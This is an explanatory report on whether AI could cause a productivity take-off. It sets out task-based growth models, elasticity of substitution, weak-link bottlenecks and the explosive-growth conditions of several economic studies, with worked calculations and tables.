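# Whether AI will cause a productivity take-off, and which bottlenecks could prevent it

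## What a productivity take-off would be

Productivity is the amount an economy produces from a given amount of work, machinery and other inputs. In the United States it has grown by roughly 2% a year over the past 150 years. A productivity take-off would be lasting growth well above that rate across the whole economy. Some economists and AI researchers expect artificial intelligence to cause one, because machines that could do most human work would remove the main limit on how fast output can grow. Others expect a few slow, essential inputs to hold output back however good AI becomes at everything else.

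### Output per hour and living standards

Statisticians measure productivity in two ways. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined, where capital includes equipment, buildings and software. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics illustrates the difference with three firms that dig trenches (*What's the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?*, 2025). Alice employs ten people, who dig a mile a day by hand. Bob employs two people and uses an excavator that costs as much as eight more workers, and his firm also digs a mile a day. Carlos has the same size crew and the same machine as Bob, but his firm digs a mile and a half a day.

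Alice's firm digs 0.1 miles a day per worker, Bob's 0.5 and Carlos's 0.75. If the excavator counts as eight workers, each firm uses ten units of input, and TFP is 0.1 for both Alice and Bob and 0.15 for Carlos. Bob's fivefold lead over Alice in labour productivity came entirely from the excavator. Carlos has a further advantage that isn't included in the count of inputs, such as better scheduling or more skill with the excavator.

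The Bureau puts US labour productivity growth at 2.1% a year since 1947. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) puts TFP growth in the private business sector lower, at 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023. Most of the gap reflects growth in capital per hour worked.

Output per person equals output per hour times the hours the average person works. People can work only so many hours, so average living standards can keep rising only if output per hour, or productivity, keeps growing. If hours stay the same, productivity growth of 2% a year doubles average income every 35 years. The economist Chad Syverson calls productivity growth the "speed limit" on material living standards in *Understanding AI and Productivity* (2026), written for the Economic Innovation Group, an American policy institute. This limit applies to the average and doesn't determine how income is divided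 between workers and the owners of capital.

### Two per cent a year since 1870

US income per person has grown at an unusually steady rate. It rose nearly 17-fold, from about $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014, as the Stanford economist Charles Jones reports in *The Facts of Economic Growth*. *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (Fernald and Jones, 2014) found that income since 1870 has stayed close to a trend of 1.95% growth a year. Even the Great Depression moved income off this trend only temporarily. A constant-growth trend fitted to the years 1880 to 1929 and extended to 1987 would have missed actual income by about 5%.

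Yet these were the years of electricity, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet. Several of these are general-purpose technologies, meaning that most of the economy uses them, they keep improving and they lead to further inventions. Many also took over some of the work of research, as Jones points out in a passage that Timothy Taylor quotes on his blog *Conversable Economist* (2026). None of them changed the long-run growth rate. For example, Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s, but people's productivity has not risen by nearly as much.

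In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the San Francisco Fed, Jones (2025) said one possible reason growth has stayed steady at 2% is that ideas are getting harder to find. An economy with only the steam engine would have run into diminishing returns, but each later great invention arrived in time to keep growth from slowing. On this reading, AI could be the latest of these inventions and would keep growth at 2% for another few decades.

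That is a serious argument against expecting faster growth simply because AI is a big invention. It has less force against the prospect of machines that could do nearly every task, since no earlier technology came close to that. The line also covers a short period by historical standards. *Economic growth under transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020) points out that the Industrial Revolution raised world growth from near zero to over 2% a year, so the long-run rate has changed at least once. Jones, who said in the same talk that he had spent his career on this chart, still found the case for a real acceleration over the next 25 years persuasive.

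### A boom, a tenfold rise or an explosion

People use "take-off" for outcomes of very different sizes. The mildest is a boom like that of 1995 to 2004, when US labour productivity grew by nearly 3% a year, about twice its rate in the 2010s. Syverson estimates that past general-purpose technologies raised annual productivity growth by 1 to 1.5 percentage points for a decade or two. Such a boom ends, so it counts as a take-off only in a loose sense.

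A tenfold rise in the growth rate would mean about 20% a year. The economist Matt Clancy, quoted in the American Enterprise Institute's *Transformative growth with AI is likely. Explosive growth is science fiction*, calculates that ten years at that pace would bring about 90 years of progress at the old one, enough "to go from covered wagons to rocket ships". Syverson writes that even an extra 5 to 10 percentage points of growth a year, which some enthusiasts forecast, has never occurred across a whole economy.

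Explosive growth, in the strict sense, is growth whose rate keeps rising, so that in the model output becomes infinite at a finite date. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, use the term more loosely, for any year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 30%, whether or not the growth rate keeps rising. Comparing with the previous peak excludes a quick rebound from a disaster. Reaching their threshold would mean that the growth rate had risen tenfold or a little more, which would not by itself meet the strict definition.

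Infinite output is physically impossible, but Trammell and Korinek treat it as a benchmark. An economy might follow a path towards it for a while, until land, energy or some other limit stopped it. They also describe a milder kind of explosion, in which the growth rate rises without bound but output stays finite at every date.

The table shows income per person on each path, starting from 1. In the explosive example, growth begins at 2% and rises in proportion to income, so it reaches 4% when income has doubled.

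| Growth path | Income after 30 years | Income after 45 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% a year, as since 1870 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 3% for ten years, then 2% | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 3% a year throughout | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| 20% a year | 237 | about 3,700 |
| Explosive, starting at 2% | 2.5 | 10 |

In the last row, the explosive economy is barely ahead of one growing at a steady 3% after 30 years, and its growth rate has reached only 5%. Its growth rate reaches 20% in year 45, and output becomes infinite in year 50. These dates are very sensitive to the initial growth rate. If growth begins at 3% instead of 2%, output becomes infinite in year 33, and income at year 30 is already ten times its initial level. "Explosive" therefore describes the shape of the growth path rather than its speed in the early decades, when it could easily be mistaken for a good boom.

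### Tasks, shoes and weak links

Most of the economics of AI and growth uses a task model, which describes production as many tasks, each done by either people or machines. Joseph Zeira introduced the approach in 1998, and Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed it. For example, people once threshed grain by hand, and now a combine harvester does it. In the model, automation means that a task switches from people to machines, which happens when machines become the cheaper way to do it. Full automation means that machines can do every essential task at lower cost than people.

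A machine can replace a worker within a task, but even a lot of one task may do little to make up for too little of another. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Formally, if the price of one input falls by 1% relative to another, buyers raise the relative quantity they use by σ%.

Trammell and Korinek use left and right shoes to illustrate a σ of zero. A shop with ten right shoes can sell at most ten pairs, however many left shoes it has. At the other extreme, where σ is infinite, the two inputs are interchangeable and buyers take whichever is cheaper.

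Real tasks lie somewhere between, and a small calculation shows why it matters so much whether σ is above or below 1. Suppose that output Y depends on two equally important tasks, in amounts A and B:

Y = (½A^r + ½B^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

A, B and Y all start at 1. Machines then take over task A and its output grows, while B stays at 1. The formula reduces to Y = 2/(1/A + 1/B) when σ is 0.5, and to Y = ((√A + √B)/2)² when σ is 2.

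| Amount of task A | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

With σ at 0.5, an unlimited amount of task A only doubles output, and a tenfold increase already delivers four fifths of that gain. The limit is lower when σ is lower. At 0.3, unlimited A raises output by only about 35%. In both cases task B is a weak link, an essential task whose slow progress limits the total (Michael Kremer's 1993 model of the idea is named after the rubber O-ring that failed on the space shuttle *Challenger*). With σ at 2 there is no limit, and the economy could even do without B. Jones and Tonetti show that the limit also applies with more than two tasks. When σ is below 1, output stays finite even with infinite amounts of every task but one.

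The calculation leaves out that automating task A frees the people who did it to do task B. Suppose half the workforce did each task. If everyone then moves to B, B's output doubles, and with σ at 0.5 total output rises to 4 instead of 2. This large gain happens only once. After that, output can grow only as fast as people get better at B, until machines learn to do B as well.

A task's cost share is the fraction of total spending that goes to it. In the same example, both tasks start with a cost share of one half. If A grows a hundredfold and σ is 0.5, A becomes so cheap that B's cost share rises to 99%. If σ is 2, B's share falls to 9%.

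The first of these outcomes is the Baumol effect, in which activities whose productivity grows slowly rise in relative price and take a growing share of spending. William Baumol described it in the 1960s, with work like live entertainment in mind. Similarly, Trammell and Korinek note that people spent much more of their income on food when it was scarce, because other goods are a poor replacement for it. As AI gets better at a task, that task may therefore make up a smaller share of the economy, and further improvements in it may add less to growth.

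### Who expects what

Erdil and Besiroglu argue that once AI can substitute for people across most work, firms can turn output into more AI workers, which then produce more output. They give about even odds that widespread automation and growth of around 30% a year will both happen by 2100. Jones and Tonetti expect automation to speed up growth, but very slowly, because output remains limited by the tasks that people still do. Acemoglu's work best represents a third position, that AI will have a modest effect for at least a decade. According to Jones and Tonetti, he calculated in 2024 that AI would raise annual total factor productivity growth by less than 0.1 percentage points.

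These positions overlap more than you would expect from the headline numbers. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices, estimated a gain of 0.7 points a year, not far short of what earlier general-purpose technologies added. The first two camps also share much of their theory about the long run. The revised version of the review by Trammell and Korinek (2023) finds that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth under almost any standard assumptions, and growth in Jones and Tonetti's own model can explode once machines take over the last weak links.

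Much of the disagreement is therefore about how strongly weak links limit output in the meantime, and *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of it to this question. The answer depends on σ and on whether automation reaches the remaining tasks quickly enough to keep them from holding everything else back. Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same σ. Energy, land, legal permission or the wish to deal with a human could each become a bottleneck (anything scarce that limits output) after machines had mastered the work itself. AI might speed up research as a whole, or only the parts done on a computer. Another disagreement is about diffusion, the spread of a technology from its first use to general and intensive use. Jones estimates that electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy, and it is unclear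 how much faster AI can do so.

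## The case that automation makes growth explode

### Machines that build machines

When output rises, people can use the extra income to buy more machines but not more workers, because the number of workers depends on births, migration and how long people choose to work. Once machines can do the work that people do, firms can use output to build more machines, which then produce more output. Erdil and Besiroglu see this as the difference between AI and inventions like electricity or the computer.

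In today's economy, the growth from this loop soon fades. Suppose that capital earns a third of national income and that σ between capital and labour is 1. Doubling the number of machines then raises output by only 26%, because the number of workers stays the same. Wear and tear still doubles, so replacing old machines eventually uses up all investment. After that, output per person grows only if better technology makes each worker more productive.

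If machines do all the work, output is simply proportional to the number of machines:

Y = AK

Here K is the number of machines and Y is output, also counted in machines. Trammell and Korinek interpret A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If people reinvest a fraction s of output, and a fraction d of the machines wears out each year, then K rises by sAK − dK. Both K and Y therefore grow at the rate

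g = sA − d

This growth rate doesn't fall as machines accumulate or depend on the number of workers, but it does depend heavily on A. Suppose that people reinvest 25% of output and 5% of machines wear out each year. If a machine takes three years to produce its own value, the economy grows by 3.3% a year, about as fast as in a good boom. If it takes one year, growth is 20%, and if it takes six months, growth is 45%. Growth stays constant as long as A is fixed. If technology also raises A, growth accelerates, and the number of machines might double in one year and triple in the next.

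To see how fast the loop might run, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated the cost of a digital worker. They assumed that the human brain performs 10^15 operations per second and used hardware prices from around 2023, which gives about $15,000 per worker. At that cost, output in their model grows by more than 30% a year if people save at least 20% of their income, a normal rate for a Western country.

The result depends heavily on how much computing it takes to match a worker. If it takes ten times as much, people would have to save all their income to reach 30% growth. Erdil and Besiroglu expect falling hardware prices to close a tenfold gap within 10 to 20 years. Their estimate also leaves out robots. They put the price of an industrial welding robot at around $100,000, and in their formula, giving every digital worker one would raise the required saving rate to more than 80%. Robots would probably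 get cheaper with mass production, but at that price the calculation works much better for office work than for construction.

A similar loop may have operated among people for most of history. More output fed more people, who did more work and had more ideas, and growth gradually sped up. The loop ended when richer families began to have fewer children, so extra output no longer produced extra workers. Erdil and Besiroglu think AI could restart it, as Tom Davidson argued in a 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy. The historical evidence offers some support for this, but estimates of output in the distant past are rough, and some economists credit institutions more than population for the acceleration.

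### Automating production and automating research

AI could take over the production of goods and services, the research that improves technology, or both. Trammell and Korinek analyse these cases separately and reach much firmer conclusions about production.

Fully automated production raises growth sharply in almost all the models they review, even if technology improves no faster than before. This remains true when some resource, such as land, is in fixed supply. Natural resources now earn less than 5% of income. If that share stayed at 5% and machines replaced labour completely, capital's share would rise from about 33% to 95%. The long-run growth rate in this model is

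growth of output = growth of TFP / (1 − capital's share)

With TFP growth of 1.2% a year, as in the United States since 1950, the formula gives 1.8% growth today and 24% after full automation. Growth would not keep accelerating, because land would limit the loop. The calculation assumes that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between land and everything else is 1. If σ is lower, land's share of income rises as machines multiply, and growth eventually slows.

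Trammell and Korinek also argue that full automation would come eventually even if AI stopped getting cheaper. As long as people can build a machine that does any job at some fixed cost, rising wages will one day make the machine cheaper than a worker. This is a good reason to expect rapid growth at some point, but it gives little basis for predicting whether that will happen in 20 years or 200.

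Automating research alone has a weaker effect. Suppose machines do all research while people remain essential to production. Better technology raises output, and higher output pays for more research machines. But ideas get harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that each 1% improvement in US technology requires research effort to rise by about 3% to sustain the same pace of progress. A 1% improvement in technology therefore leads to a further improvement of a third of a per cent, then a ninth, and so on. The total approaches 1.5%, so the feedback adds half to the original improvement and then fades.

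Growth could still surge before it fades. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the stock of Nvidia chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The computing power of these chips had doubled about every ten months over the previous six years. The surge might last long enough for researchers to automate production too. If both research and production are automated, growth is explosive in the strict sense in most of the models they review.

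Economic data show no sign of a take-off so far. Growth isn't rising, and computers' share of investment isn't growing rapidly. But these figures would give little warning of a take-off that began in research, so they are only weak evidence against one. This also makes the theory hard to test before a take-off happens.

### The condition for an explosion

The estimate that each 1% improvement takes 3% more research is an average for the whole economy. Progress in chips and software, which automated research would run on, has required much less additional effort. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin, Korinek and colleagues (2026) work out what happens when research in one field speeds up research in others.

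In the model, each field has its own rate of diminishing returns, β. When a technology improves by 1%, research effort must rise by β% to keep it improving at the same pace. The model uses a β of about 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for general research. The low figure for hardware reflects the history of computer chips, which improved about five times as fast as the number of researchers grew.

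The fields are linked through the amount of AI work the economy can run, which depends on the number of chips, their speed and how efficiently the software uses them. Suppose this amount, written C in the formulas, rises by 1%.

 It then feeds back into C in four ways:

- **Software research.** If machines do a fraction f_S of the tasks, research effort rises by f_S% and software improves by f_S/β_S%.
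- **Hardware research.** Chips improve by f_H/β_H% in the same way.
- **General research.** Technology elsewhere improves by f_G/β_G%. Output rises by 1/(1 − α) times as much, where α is capital's share of income, because firms also add ordinary equipment. Part of the extra output buys more chips.
- **Production.** If machines do a fraction f_Y of the tasks in producing goods and services, output rises by f_Y%, which also buys more chips.

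Growth is explosive if these effects together exceed the original 1%, because each round of improvement is then larger than the last. In this simplified version of the model, the condition is

f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_G/((1 − α)β_G) + f_Y > 1

Davidson and colleagues call the software and hardware terms together the technological feedback loop. The other two terms form the economic loop, in which higher output finances more research.

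If machines do the same fraction f of tasks in software and hardware research and none elsewhere, the condition becomes f/1 + f/0.2 = 6f > 1, so the threshold is 17%. If machines do a fraction f of tasks everywhere and α is one third, the left side is about 7.5f, so the threshold is 13%. Both match the paper's thresholds. The table applies the formula to other cases.

| What machines do | Left side of the condition | Result |
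|---|---|---|
| All general research, nothing else | 0.48 | The loop fades |
| All software research, nothing else | 1.0 | On the boundary |
| All hardware research, nothing else | 5.0 | Explosive |
| All software research, 5% of tasks elsewhere | 1.3 | Explosive |

The last row is the case that Davidson and colleagues simulated, using recent trends in AI progress. Output became infinite after about six years.

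The 13% threshold seems very low, but it depends on the baseline assumption that σ is 1. If σ were below 1, the automated tasks' share of costs would shrink, and automation fixed at 13% could never make growth explode. Davidson and colleagues find that their result still holds with bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough, which is a much more demanding requirement.

The result also depends on the values of β. Some of the evidence for software comes from chess engines, whose programmers can measure the effect of a change quickly and easily. Improving a large AI model may take more effort. If β for software were 1.5 instead of 1, the left side in the simulated case would fall to 0.99, just short of an explosion. Hardware accounts for five sixths of the total behind the 17% threshold, and its low β may partly reflect help from other industries. If β for hardware were 0.5,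 the threshold would double to 33%.

The six-year date is less reliable than the condition because the simulation assumes investment rates that the paper calls unrealistic. The condition determines whether growth would keep accelerating under the model's assumptions, but in an economy just above the threshold, the acceleration could take decades to become noticeable.

### Large gains before full automation

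Growth could also be very fast for a time when σ is below 1 and people still do some essential tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu consider an economy in which machines supply unlimited amounts of most tasks and all workers move to the fraction f that remains. Output then rises by a factor of

(1/f)^(1/(1 − σ))

If σ is 0.5, output rises fourfold when machines take over half of all tasks, as in the example with tasks A and B, and a hundredfold when they take over 90%. These are one-off gains, but if the hundredfold rise happened within 17 years, growth would average more than 30% a year over that period.

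The formula gives an upper limit, because real machines would supply only finite amounts of each task. If AI added only nine times the existing human input to every task, even full automation would raise output no more than tenfold. The gain also depends heavily on σ. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for σ between capital and labour in the United States. With 10% of tasks left to people, output would rise 66-fold at the bottom of that range and about 50 million-fold at the top. The upper figure seems implausible as a forecast, which suggests that the formula is of little use when σ is close to 1.

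Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a simulation that adds costs and delays to this account. Epoch AI is a research institute that studies AI trends. Erdil and Besiroglu helped build the model, so it isn't an independent check on their review. In GATE, investment pays for chips and for research into better hardware and software. More computing power allows AI to do more tasks, which raises output and funds further investment. Expanding chip production quickly is expensive, and research has diminishing returns.

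The link between computing power and automation is a strong assumption. According to Epoch AI's documentation, AI can by default do every task once training has used about 10^36.5 operations, adjusted for improvements in software. The largest training run at the start of 2025 used about 5 × 10^25, roughly 11 orders of magnitude less. The threshold for full automation comes from comparisons with the human brain and evolution, and the documentation allows a range from 10^33 to 10^41. In the default version, investors also know for certain that full automation will come.

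Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, with σ at about 0.61, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. It passes 30% a year when AI has automated between 50% and 70%. They had expected weak links to hold growth back more.

The formula above implies that, with σ at 0.61, automating 30% of tasks can raise output at most about 2.5-fold, which equals five years of growth at 20%. GATE reaches such high rates early because enormous investment produces this gain within a few years. The model sets investment to maximise people's welfare over time, which would have meant spending $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. Potlogea and Ho compare this with the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had committed to their Stargate data centres.

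The default settings also give growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call "far too aggressive to be plausible". They then added three obstacles. Investors were unsure how much AI could automate, developers failed to capture much of the value of their research, and workers could not move to new tasks. Growth was still 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks, and it became explosive near full automation. Even with the first two obstacles, the planner invested about 15% of world output in AI from the start. The results are therefore better evidence of what an economy could do if it put everything into automation than of what investors will do.

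*GATE* (2025), the technical paper, explains that the model leaves out technological progress outside AI, which would add to growth, and any shortage of training data, which could delay automation. The model also assumes that software can replace people in every task without robots. Epoch AI advises readers to treat the results as a description of how the loop works rather than as precise predictions.

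### Nine objections

Erdil and Besiroglu separately assess nine reasons why AI that could replace most human labour might still not cause explosive growth in their looser sense of 30% a year.

| Objection | Their main reply | Would it block explosive growth? |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | The possible gains are huge, and cheaper computing makes limits harder to enforce | Unlikely |
| Land, energy or equipment runs short | Output could grow about a hundredfold before land or energy ran out | Unlikely |
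| Automation takes many decades | The slowest plausible transition is 30 to 40 years, and most of the gain comes at the end | Unlikely |
| AI doesn't reliably do what people want | People would keep some tasks, but probably too few | Unlikely |
| Official statistics miss the growth | Past revisions of output figures show little consistent bias | Unlikely |
| Research is harder than expected | More digital workers would raise output even without new ideas | Very unlikely |
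| Customers prefer human workers | This would probably protect only 5% to 10% of tasks | Very unlikely |
| Earlier inventions didn't speed up growth | None of them allowed investment to multiply labour | Very unlikely |
| Physics sets limits | The economy is still far below them | Very unlikely |

On regulation, they point to the Industrial Revolution. Britain banned skilled workers from emigrating and firms from exporting machinery, but people smuggled out machines and blueprints from the 1780s onwards, and the government had lifted the bans by the 1840s. This is good evidence that one country can't keep a valuable technology to itself, but weaker evidence about whether governments can slow a technology's use at home, for instance by requiring a human doctor or judge.

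Their reply about slow automation is stronger. Suppose σ is 0.5 and machines take over 1% of the original tasks every year. By the formula for one-off gains, growth averages 2.8% a year while the first half of the tasks switches to machines. It averages 8% while the share left to people falls from 50% to 10%, and 32% over the five years it takes to fall from 10% to 5%. Steady automation can therefore produce unremarkable growth for half a century and still end in explosive growth. This holds only if automation doesn't slow down as it reaches the hardest tasks.

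These verdicts are compatible with Erdil and Besiroglu's roughly even odds of explosive growth this century. If each of the five "unlikely" objections independently had a 15% chance of being right, the chance that all five were wrong would be 44%. Erdil and Besiroglu think the objections tend to be right or wrong together, which would raise that chance somewhat. In their conclusion, they make the even odds conditional on AI that can do nearly everything and call a figure below 20% unreasonably low.

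Several of their replies rely on the same value of σ. The range they cite describes how easily equipment replaces workers in the economy as a whole, but σ between individual tasks could be lower. They discuss a pessimistic case in which σ is one third and people must still do a quarter of all tasks, perhaps because AI is too unreliable to work without supervision. Automation would then raise output eightfold in total. If that increase took more than eight years, growth would average less than 30% a year.

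## The case that weak links keep growth slow

Jones and Tonetti accept that growth could explode once machines do everything. Their argument is about the decades before then, when machines do most tasks extremely well and people still do the rest.

### From a rubber seal to the whole economy

The idea of weak links goes back to Michael Kremer's O-ring model of 1993. In the model, a product passes through many tasks, and a mistake in any of them destroys part of its value. Output is proportional to

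q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

where each q measures how well someone does one task, from 0 for complete failure to 1 for perfect work. If workers do ten tasks at 0.99 each, the product keeps 90% of its full value. If one task slips to 0.5, the product keeps 46%, and perfect work on the other nine would raise that only to 50%. On *Challenger*, the weak task was a seal that became brittle in the cold, and better engines could not have made up for it.

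Since q can't rise above 1, Kremer's model describes failure better than growth. In 2011 Charles Jones applied the idea to the goods that firms buy from one another, such as electricity and transport. When σ between these goods is below 1, a factory with an unreliable power supply can't make up for it with better equipment, so its customers run short too. Jones used these chains of shortages to explain part of the gap between rich and poor countries.

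Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the idea of weak links to AI in 2019. In their model, neither machines nor people get better at any given task, and automation spreads at a rate fixed in advance. When σ is below 1, each step of automation has two opposite effects. Workers concentrate on fewer tasks, so the human tasks become less scarce. The existing machines spread over more tasks, so each automated task gets fewer of them. Aghion and his co-authors concluded that bottlenecks may hold growth back, but that growth could explode if AI fully automated both production and research.

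In a 2024 paper, Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu added machines that improve over time. As Jones and Tonetti explain, better machines reduce capital's share of income when σ is below 1, while automation raises it, and the two effects can balance. An economy can then grow at a steady rate for a long time while machines take over more and more work. That would fit the constant 2% growth since 1870 even if automation was important.

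### The value of unlimited software

How much would the economy gain if AI did some of its tasks infinitely well? Jones and Tonetti derive a formula that needs only σ and the cost share of those tasks, s. Let M be the output of the tasks that AI takes over and H the output of all the others. Total output Y is given by

Y^r = aM^r + bH^r, where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Here a and b measure how important each group of tasks is. In competitive markets, the cost share of each group equals its term divided by Y^r. The first term is therefore sY^r and the second is (1 − s)Y^r.

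When σ is below 1, r is negative, so M^r falls to zero as M becomes infinite. Only the second term remains, and if H hasn't changed, the new value of Y^r is (1 − s) times the old one. Raising both sides to the power 1/r gives

new output / old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of US output. With σ at 0.5, unlimited software would raise output by 2%, and with σ at 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, by only 0.9%. They assume that cognitive work, meaning anything that someone could do remotely on a computer, earns half of all labour income, or a third of total income. At σ = 0.3, unlimited cognitive work would raise output by about 19%.

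A 19% gain is surprisingly low for infinite productivity in a third of the economy, and one reason is that the formula holds the output of the other tasks fixed. It assumes that programmers, accountants and lawyers would have nothing left to do, but that none of them would become nurses or electricians. If the freed resources moved to the other tasks, those tasks would have 1/(1 − s) times as many inputs, and output would rise by that factor again. The exponent would then be 1/(1 − σ) instead of σ/(1 − σ), and the gain from unlimited cognitive work would rise from 19% to 78%. The 78% is this report's calculation, not Jones and Tonetti's. It uses the formula that Erdil and Besiroglu apply to large gains before full automation, with the share left to people and existing machines set at two thirds.

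| σ | Software, other tasks fixed | Software, resources move | Cognitive work, other tasks fixed | Cognitive work, resources move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 2.6% | 11% | 66% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 2.9% | 19% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 4.1% | 50% | 125% |
| 0.75 | 6.2% | 8.4% | 238% | 406% |

The gain from moving resources doesn't depend on σ. Freeing a third of the economy's inputs gives the other tasks 50% more to work with, even if tasks can't substitute for each other at all. But the 78% assumes that the freed resources suit every remaining task, including those that machines already do. If the freed workers instead double the labour in the remaining human tasks, while the number of machines elsewhere stays the same, the gain at σ = 0.3 is 48%. It would approach 78% as firms invested in more equipment.

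The effect on annual growth also depends on how quickly the gains arrive. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) cites the 19% figure and predicts that changes of this size will take a few decades. Spread over 20 years, a 19% gain adds 0.9 percentage points to annual growth, and a 78% gain adds about 2.9. The smaller gain would be similar to the contribution of earlier general-purpose technologies. The larger gain would more than double the US growth rate, but only for those 20 years.

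Weak links are also less restrictive when automation covers most of the economy. Jones writes in his May 2026 slides that making 17 of 20 links infinitely strong can have modest effects. If the 20 links have equal cost shares and σ is 0.3, output rises 2.3-fold if the resources in the other three stay fixed and 15-fold if resources move to them. Neither increase is modest, although automating 17 of 20 links could take a very long time.

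Computers offer some evidence that weak links matter. Jones and Tonetti report that the share of US business income paid to computers and related equipment rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. Computing power grew enormously over that period, but its price fell even faster. A σ below 1 would produce this pattern. But the figures come from data published in 2024, so we can infer little from them about the later boom in spending on AI chips.

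### What automation did between 1950 and 2023

To find out how much automation has contributed to growth, Jones and Tonetti divide TFP growth into two parts:

TFP growth = general improvement + capital's share × machines' lead

General improvement includes people getting better at individual tasks, as well as anything that raises productivity in all tasks at once. Machines' lead is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs. For US private business between 1950 and 2023, the figures are roughly

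1.2% = −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%

On this estimate, people hardly improved. This is more plausible given that the figures leave out the effect of more education. Jones and Tonetti suspect that, without a computer, a college graduate today would not be much better at inverting a matrix or writing an essay than a graduate in 1950.

Official statistics don't report either part, so Jones and Tonetti work them out from the pace of automation. Output per hour, adjusted for changes in labour's share of income, grew by 2.3% a year. With σ at 0.3, a 1% fall in the number of human tasks makes labour 1/(1 − 0.3) = 1.43% more effective, because workers concentrate on fewer tasks. The number of human tasks fell by 1.7% a year, which accounts for 2.4 points of growth. This leaves −0.1 points for general improvement.

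For this calculation, Jones and Tonetti also assume that the tasks machines take over use, on average, at least as much labour as the others. They base this on Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines easily do things that are hard for people, such as complicated arithmetic, but have difficulty with things that are easy for people, such as walking. If the assumption holds, general improvement is at most −0.1% and machines' lead is at least 3.6 points. In the five individual industries they studied, machines improved between 3.2 and 9.5 points a year faster than people, with the largest lead in computer manufacturing.

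Automating a task doesn't immediately raise productivity, because the machine costs the same as the worker when it takes over. Productivity rises afterwards as the machine improves. With growth 3.6 percentage points a year faster than a worker's, the machine's productivity doubles relative to the worker's in about 20 years.

Jones and Tonetti estimate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task, 87% of TFP growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. Machines would have become so cheap that capital's share of income fell almost to zero, and further improvements in them would have been worth almost nothing. In fact, machines kept taking over new tasks, and capital's share was 42% in 2023. For agriculture, the estimated loss is only 28%. If automation stops in 1987 instead, the loss is 20% for computers and at least 50% for cars, retail and software.

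This result supports both sides. It means that better machines can't raise growth for long unless they take on new tasks, but that faster automation should raise growth a lot.

The weakest part of the evidence is the pace of automation, because it relies on a language model's estimates. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list 100 to 150 essential tasks for each sector and estimate how far machines had taken over each task in different years. For private business as a whole, the average rose from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. In January 2026 Jones and Tonetti called this measurement the "weak link" in their results and said they planned to improve it.

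Their instructions for listing tasks may bias the estimate. The cars list, for example, could include only tasks that carmakers already did in 1950, which excluded later work such as keeping factory software secure. If people do most of the newer work, 81% is too high. Jones and Tonetti treat inventions as new ways of doing old tasks, such as using a tractor to till soil. This keeps the model simple, but it makes automation look like steady progress through a fixed list.

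The conclusions depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If automation was actually half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, machines' lead falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and general improvement accounts for 1.1 of the 1.2 points of TFP growth. Jones and Tonetti don't report how much growth would then have disappeared without automation after 1950. But capital's share never rose much above 42%, so a lead of 0.1 points could explain only about 0.04 points of annual growth. These are minimum estimates, so automation might have mattered more, but the method could no longer show it.

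The choice of σ has a smaller effect. With σ at 0.1, at least 57% of growth would have disappeared. With σ at 0.5, the loss is 134%, which means productivity would have fallen. In their January 2026 slides, *Past Automation and Future AI*, Jones and Tonetti used 0.5 as their main value and found that halving the pace of automation cut this loss from 134% to 45%. The 87% is therefore best read as a sign that automation could explain most of past growth, not as a measurement of how much it did.

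### Two simulations of the future

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. The economy spends part of its output on finding new ideas, which make machines much better and people slightly better. As machines improve and wages rise, machines become cheaper than people for more tasks, which raises output and funds more research. But ideas get harder to find, at the rate that Bloom and colleagues estimated for the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti assume, based on introspection, that people get better at their tasks by 0.5% a year.

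In one simulation, AI continues the pattern of the past 70 years, and machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. In a second, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they did in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Each simulation has three possible endings: machines eventually take over every task, people keep 3% of tasks forever, or the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it.

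| | AI continues past patterns | All machines improve as computers did |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in income per person at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | Over 6% in 2030, nearly 10% in 2040 |
| If machines take over every task | Growth explodes, but only after 2100 | Income becomes infinite around 2060 |
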